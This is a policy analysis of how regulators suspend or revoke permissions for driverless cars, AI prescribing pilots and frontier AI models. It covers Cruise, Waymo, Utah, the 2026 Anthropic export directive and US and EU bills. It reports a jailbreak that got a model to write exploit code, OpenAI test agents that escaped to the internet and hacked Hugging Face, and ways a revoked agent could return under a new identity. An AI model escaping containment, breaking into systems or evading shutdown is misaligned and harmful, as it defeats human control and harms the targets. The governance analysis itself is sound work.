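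On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. In its order, which the San Francisco broadcaster KQED obtained, the DMV wrote that Cruise "failed to disclose that the AV executed a pullover maneuver" that may have injured the woman further. The CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites several grounds, including that the cars' performance showed they were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented "information related to safety" of its technology. The DMV set no end date but gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still work on the fault.

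Cruise could address the first ground with engineering, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a collision. A software update could not address the second ground, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of one crash has to doubt its accounts of the others, including those in which the cars appear to have done well.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Staff planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, and nobody at Cruise described the dragging aloud. But a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the video clearly, or at all. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude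 towards regulators and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators.

Cruise chose and paid its investigator, the same arrangement that made Gujarat's pollution auditors unreliable. Most of the findings embarrassed Cruise, which makes them more believable. The conclusion about intent deserves more caution because it was the most useful to Cruise, particularly since the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. In any case, the DMV's rule on misrepresentation, as the agency cited it, does not mention intent. Like FERC's duty of candour, it protects the information the regulator receives, whether a company hides a fact deliberately or allows a bad connection to obscure it.

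The financial penalties arrived during 2024.

| Month | Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | CPUC | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| September | NHTSA | Crash reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million, and closer reporting on its operations and software updates |
| November | Federal prosecutors | A false report to NHTSA | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years |

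The fines add up to about $2.1 million, or about 0.02 per cent of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the robotaxi business when it stopped funding it in December 2024. They can hardly have influenced that decision. The suspension did far more damage. Within weeks Cruise had halted driverless operations across the country and its chief executive had resigned, and it never resumed its driverless taxi service in California. But General Motors attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and a company with a less expensive path to profit might have waited to regain its permits.

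Cruise's silence is also hard to explain as a calculated gamble. Discovery was almost certain, because a badly injured woman, her rescuers and other witnesses had been there, and several agencies were asking for the same video. Disclosing the dragging on 3 October would at worst have brought forward a suspension on safety grounds alone. The threat of losing a permit does little to deter people who are not thinking about it. That is a reason to require companies to describe every crash in writing, movement by movement, instead of relying on what officials notice in a video.

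### Waymo's ban from freeways

The 2026 rules gave the DMV more options between a warning and a full suspension. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide After California Calls Them An ‘Imminent Hazard’* (2026) reports that the agency can now impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, and that police can cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The citations give the DMV a record of bad driving that does not come from the company.

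Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News quotes the DMV as saying that a violation can lead to restrictions or suspension "depending on the circumstances of the incident". The California DMV changed a draft of the rule after commenters objected that it went further than the statute.

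The DMV restricted Waymo about six months after the new rules took effect. Waymo had begun freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo paused the service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles, updated their software and started returning to freeways in July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

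On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any Californian freeway, for passengers or testing. The agency found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week.

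Limiting the scope of Waymo's permission is defensible because the DMV did not accuse the company of hiding anything. If a regulator can trust a company's reports, it can work out where the product is dangerous and withdraw permission for those places only. If the DMV had concluded that Waymo was lying about roadworks, it would have had no good reason to rely on Waymo's figures for city streets.

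A full suspension might also have made the roads more dangerous. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than cars with human drivers. If that is roughly right, moving half a million weekly trips back to human drivers would cause more injuries. The comparison is less useful for freeways, because Waymo has carried passengers on them for only about a year, with long interruptions.

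Whether the freeway is the right boundary depends on what causes the fault. Waymo said in its recall filing that the software was either "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognize the construction zone. The first problem could well be limited to fast roads. Failing to recognize a construction zone could also put a car among workers on a city street, though probably at a lower speed.

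Deciding when to lift the ban is harder. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came after incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective action. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and will review Waymo's submission. But the summer's corrections failed within four months, which could have happened without any dishonesty.

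A short run of successes would prove little. A car that wrongly enters one in every 200 freeway closures would still handle 100 in a row correctly about 61 per cent of the time. The DMV would need to see roughly 600 closures handled without a mistake before the chance of such a car passing by luck fell to 5 per cent. Waymo can gather this evidence without endangering road workers, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV could also set up its own closures at places and times Waymo does not know in advance.

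### Withheld safety information in Britain

California treated Cruise's omissions as a reason to suspend its permits, and federal prosecutors handled the false report separately. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines permits and criminal offences in one scheme. The transport secretary can authorize a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles for judging this, and the Act requires them to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

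Each authorized vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must make sure that the vehicle keeps meeting the test, including after every software update. A vehicle that can travel without anyone on board ready to take over also needs a licensed operator to oversee journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The regulator would first hold the self-driving entity responsible if a software fault caused a robotaxi to hit a cyclist, and the operator if the car broke down in a tunnel and nobody came for it. One company can hold both roles.

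The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and can also impose lesser sanctions, including fines and orders to fix a problem. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it must provide. The company must name a person responsible for the information, and prosecutors may charge that person too. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence connected with a death or serious injury.

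Silence like Cruise's could fall within the basic offence, since the Act covers withholding information as well as lying. The aggravated offence is aimed at a company that hides a danger which then hurts somebody. It would fit Cruise less well, because the woman had already been injured when the company did not mention the dragging. Personal liability covers people like Crown's departed executives, whom Victoria's regulator could not reach. It could also lead the named person to report too much out of caution, but in a safety regime that is a smaller problem than reporting too little.

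Britain does not yet know how well this works. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the main scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it expected the full scheme to be running in the second half of 2027, and that it would bring forward a separate permit for small passenger pilots to spring 2026. On that timetable, no company yet holds an authorization that could be revoked.

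### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah gives AI systems a weaker kind of permission. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. A 2024 statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession sign an agreement not to enforce particular rules against a named company for up to 12 months, but the company receives no licence. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in taking part.

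The state can therefore act faster than FERC or the DMV. A company without a property right has little basis for demanding the prompt hearing that the horse trainer John Barchi won at the Supreme Court. Once the agreement ends, the ordinary ban applies again. Patients can still turn to doctors and pharmacists, at least while the pilots are small. That may change, because many Utah patients have trouble finding a doctor, which was one reason for the pilots.

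The first company, Doctronic, signed in October 2025. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days and may not start new ones or change a dose. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void.

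Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 objecting to the pilot, about which the board had not been consulted (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

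The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and tightened a rule that the company could have met too easily. At first, physicians had to check every renewal in advance until Doctronic had filled 250 prescriptions in total. If 240 of those had been for one common group of drugs, the AI could then have renewed all the others without prior review after only ten examples. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs.

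Nolla Health, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further than Doctronic because its AI writes initial prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels for acne. It is not allowed to treat minors, pregnant patients or severe cases. Physicians review its work in three stages, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the patient numbers for these stages.

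| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy; two physicians must approve it |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in a weekly review after the AI has sent it |
| After the 500th | A sample of at least 10 per cent, once a month |

Nolla needs the Office's approval to move from one stage to the next. Its AI must have agreed with the physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and missed no "hard stop", a sign such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. The second condition is a weak test when few patients have a hard stop. If five of the first 100 patients have one, software that misses 20 per cent of hard stops would have about a one-in-three chance of catching them all. By the 500th patient there would be about 25, and the same software would have less than a 1 per cent chance of catching them all.

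The agreement rate has a different weakness, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve it out of habit. To test for this, physicians could write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's. The state has already taken one useful precaution by having the licensing board, rather than Nolla, choose the physician who oversees the reviews.

In the last stage, a new fault could go undetected for some time. If the AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and six are wrong, a random check of 30 has about a 47 per cent chance of including any of them. The other reporting duties therefore matter more as the pilot grows. The Office requires monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops, referrals to physicians and complaints. A company must report a critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and Cybernews' *AI can now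 prescribe acne medication in Utah* confirms that this deadline applies to Nolla.

Such a report immediately returns the AI to full review by physicians. The company has accepted this suspension in advance, so the state does not have to prove anything before patients are protected. The suspension also gives the company a reason not to report events, since every report takes up its physicians' time. The incentive is tolerable as long as full review is a modest burden and the state ends the agreement of any company that hides an event. The Office also has outside auditors examine decision records with patients' identities removed, which gives it some chance of finding what a company left out.

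Nolla's terms are less clear about changes to the AI itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and any amendment needs every party's written consent. That plainly covers a new drug or a new group of patients. But the clause governs the proposal, so Nolla could retrain the model without an amendment unless the proposal specifies the model's version. A change control plan like the FDA's would close that gap. Utah could get much of the same protection by returning any substantially changed model to the first stage, where two physicians would check its next 100 patients before a prescription reached the pharmacy.

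## Government powers to halt or withdraw AI models

California could take Waymo off the freeways because Waymo held a permit that the state could restrict. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, hold no comparable permit in the United States. When the federal government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export-control law. Members of Congress have since proposed powers specifically for restricting AI models, and the European Union has begun to apply its own. These powers differ in who may use them, what evidence they require, how long restrictions can last, and whether a developer can lose the right to offer a model because of dishonesty or an undisclosed change.

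### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help.

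Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's intervention to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) later reported that, in the administration's view, the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

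On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either of two AI models. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everybody.

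Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that developers would have to stop releasing new models if every such discovery led to a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

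Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to lose in the dispute. But as the legal scholar Perez noted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders had nothing to compare Anthropic's results with.

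Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked for that evidence on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. FERC had answered most of the equivalent questions about Enron in its orders before Enron's authority ended.

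The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

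These promises resemble the conditions of a licence, but they bind one company and no statute specifies what happens if it breaks them. Similarly, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request and under protest, although it had received no directive and, as Perez points out, had only voluntary agreements with the government.

### A new licence requirement

Lutnick's letter created a new licence requirement rather than revoking an existing licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but nobody had needed an export licence for these models before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls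 Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

FERC could accuse Enron of breaking the conditions of its authority. The Commerce Department had made no prior finding about Fable 5 and had attached no conditions to its release, so it did not have to prove a breach, and Anthropic could not cite compliance with any terms in its defence. Anthropic also had no licence that could be protected by section 558(c), which gives licence holders a second chance to comply. In any case, Congress has exempted export-control decisions from that section.

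The department's legal authority was also open to question. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. To restrict foreigners inside the United States, the department also had to show that the company was "releasing" technology to them. Harvard Law Review doubts that it was, because users see the model's replies but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. The government could answer that a rival can collect enough replies to train an imitation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A software company sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

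### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the June letter, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill, H.R. 9925, has a fuller procedure and would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require a licence for organizations that examine the largest developers, but not for developers themselves.

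A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization. This verifier would see the company's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers, and would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

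- The verifier's plan, which describes its methods, is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it has verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has not met its other duties under the Act.

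This is much like the conditional authority that FERC used. The first ground covers deception, the third covers a change in status, and the fifth does not imply fault. The fourth exempts a verifier that reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. Reporting problems therefore helps a verifier keep its licence, whereas Gujarat's auditors had an incentive not to report them.

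The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and the bill leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would have little to lose besides its licence. Compulsory revocation may be too severe for a new market, because if only two or three verifiers exist, an official may avoid making a finding that would leave a large developer without a verifier. Victoria's regulator faced a similar problem with Crown.

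#### Changes and false statements

A developer would have to publish a report on a substantially modified model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments before or when it releases the model. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. A developer could argue that this wording doesn't cover retraining a model to be more capable while offering it in the same way. The under secretary would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

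Verifiers provide a second check, which FERC did not have at Enron. A verifier must tell the under secretary within seven days if new information shows that a developer's earlier statement about its corrective actions has become inaccurate or is materially misleading. The verifier must also report if a changed model no longer meets the standard.

A developer that deceives its verifier or the government would be fined but would not lose permission to operate. The fine for a material misstatement about corrective actions could reach $1 million a day. For false information in a developer's registration, it would be only $10,000 a day, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Registration is the closest thing to a permit, because a large developer may not develop or operate a covered model without it. But developers register only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the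 bill gives the under secretary no power to cancel a registration.

#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could halt a model only if its development, release or internal use presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The procedure has several steps:

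1. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary explains why in writing and offers the chance promptly afterwards.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must disclose the evidence, bear the burden of proof and decide within 30 days of the request.
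4. The secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

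This is far better than the June letter, which gave no reasons, no end date and no way to get the shutdown lifted. But the provisional stage has a serious gap. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A secretary could let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, longer than the 18-day June shutdown, and never have to defend the evidence to a judge.

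A second gap may let other agencies restrict models without an emergency order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes these orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency that gave a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use, could argue that this limit did not apply to it.

The Act's coverage could also become outdated. The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If better training methods let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

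The bill is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised version would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original would block states from adding new obligations on developers in several areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

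### Other American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach. About 1,200 of its AI agents had found a way to communicate with one another and reach the internet during an internal test of hacking ability, and 700 of them had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

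The bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with a penalty of up to $2 million a day if they don't. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could pay up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Yet the bill might not cover the OpenAI breach that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would require a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

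Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the proposal closest to a revocable licence. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks and pause some other advanced work. Companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models below that level, and approval before each deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A company that broke the law could lose its authorization, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

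Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft bill that would let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which relied on reporting by Politico. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would review the department's evidence only after a final order. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before a suspension, which protects developers better but would take longer in an emergency unless the court could act within hours.

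| Proposal | Who could halt a model | On what ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | In committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The system is potentially dangerous | In committee |
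| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | With lawmakers |

Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

### The EU AI Act

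The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, to show that the system meets set requirements before putting it on the market. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, it must repeat the assessment. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. This is similar to the FDA's change control plans.

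An outside body assesses some of these systems and issues certificates that last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. If the body later finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. This is close to the American rule on second chances, but it applies to few systems. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, providers assess themselves and hold no certificate. National authorities can still order them to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

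General-purpose models, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI make, fall under separate rules and need no certificate either. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. Where necessary, it can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with no fixed end date. A provider that gives the Commission misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but does not automatically lose the right to offer the model.

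The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to take effect that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

### How often anybody stops a harmful system

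Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents, using a protocol he had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system.

Perez also found that, where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and AI agents. A new power to issue shutdown orders would therefore help more with a system that spreads false information than with an agent that nobody can reliably switch off.

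The 80 per cent figure is uncertain. A collection of harmful incidents leaves out systems that somebody stopped before they did harm, so it probably understates how often stopping works. Judging whether a stop "would have been possible" also requires guessing about events that did not happen. Using two models from different laboratories reduces the effect of errors specific to one model, but both could make the same mistake when a news report gives little detail.

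Perez's survey of the law depends less on such guesses. It covered 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve and when operation may resume. The EU's Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, but doesn't specify who should press it or when.

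### The dispute over licensing AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known case for a revocable AI licence. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI work and be able to revoke those licences. A licence gives the developer something valuable to lose, and it lets the regulator impose reporting duties and act before anyone is hurt. Sanders and Casar have since put a version of the idea in their bill, and LawAI notes that senior Trump administration officials had also talked of considering compulsory licensing modelled on the FDA.

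President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary reviews and expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway. Critics of the shutdown included supporters of formal oversight. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called it reckless and described export control as the "least answerable instrument" available. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the lack of proportionate remedies and a trusted process for evaluating models, which leaves officials with blunt tools.

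Opponents worry first about entry barriers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry in fewer companies and would be hard to enforce as the cost of training models fell. A $20 million licence application would add 0.2 per cent to a $10 billion development budget and 20 per cent to a $100 million one. Legislators can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, but every exemption reduces their control over capable models that are cheap to train.

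Another objection is capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Anthropic's draft bill raises this concern because the company would be subject to the rules it wrote, and critics regard its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion as high. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same thresholds, which could mean that Anthropic's views are mainstream or that they are influential. The act's sponsors evidently took the risk of capture among verifiers seriously, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on verifiers' independence and on barriers to new verifiers.

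The tests behind a licence may also be too weak to support it. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days after launch, the government ordered the model restricted because of a technique it had learned about from Amazon. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The company has proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. Until regulators adopt such a scale, a licence condition that safeguards must be "effective" would let them revoke almost any developer's licence, since every known safeguard has some weakness. This is a reason to monitor models after release and apply graded sanctions, rather than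 rely on a single approval beforehand.

The objection that officials might misuse a licence for political ends became stronger in June. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. Nobody has shown that it was, and Amazon's report gives another explanation. But the department published no standard and no comparison with other models, so outsiders could not rule out that Anthropic was being singled out.

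A licensing agency would have this kind of power over every covered release. But the lack of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic, and a statute requiring written grounds and prompt court review would have forced the department to explain itself. The risk of misuse is therefore a stronger argument against unreviewable powers, including the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, than against licensing itself.

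## Designing conditional authority for AI agents

An order that halts a model affects everyone who uses it, including honest users. Conditional authority could be narrower if it covered one company's use of one AI agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as trading or sending messages, with limited human direction. Besides a model, an agent has instructions, software tools, permissions and stored notes, which may come from several companies and can change overnight. A regulator therefore has to decide who holds the authority and exactly what it covers.

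### Who holds the authority

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that everyone involved has a defined role. Agents strain all three assumptions. If an insurer's agent wrongly refuses a claim, the fault may lie with the developer that trained the model, the software firm that wrote its instructions, or the insurer that gave it too much discretion. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem.

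Anthropic set an AI agent to run a small office shop. The agent did much better in Anthropic's offices once it had improved models and better oversight, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. A developer's good results with an agent in one workplace may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in another.

If the danger lies in the model, the developer is the obvious party to hold the authority, because it can retrain the model. But if one authority covered everything the model did, revoking it over one dishonest customer could deprive 400 honest customers of their agents. A regulator could instead authorize each agent separately and suspend one without affecting the rest. However, an agent has no money to pay a fine and no future profits to lose, so the threat of revocation deters it only if its training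 has made it respond to such threats.

The company that deploys the agent is usually the best holder of the authority. It chooses the task, sets the limits and earns the profit, so it has a stake in keeping that authority. The developer should have separate duties, chiefly to tell its customers about changes to the model. Britain similarly divides responsibility for driverless vehicles between the company behind the driving system and the operator of the journeys. This arrangement works less well for consumers, because someone who asks an agent to buy shoes cannot be expected to file reports with a regulator. In that case, the company that runs the agent service should hold the authority.

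### Copies and new names

The regulator still needs to identify individual agents, at least to know which one to switch off. This is hard because nothing physical separates one agent from another. If a company runs the same model in 5,000 sessions at once, it has one agent or 5,000, depending on whether the regulator counts models or sessions. The company can also let the sessions share a memory, or pass a half-finished task from one model to another. Lawyers have begun to work on the problem, for example in *How to Count AIs*, a forthcoming article on liability by Arbel and colleagues.

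Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers for separate instances of a system, such as a single chat session, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each identifier would lead to information about the system, including its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. This would let a bank or shop check an agent before dealing with it. It would not stop a revoked agent from coming back, which could happen in several ways:

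- The company runs the same files under a new account.
- Somebody changes a few of the model's weights. The agent acts as before, but its digital fingerprint no longer matches the revoked one.
- A different company deploys an identical agent.
- The company copies the old agent's instructions and notes to a new model, which carries on where the old one stopped.

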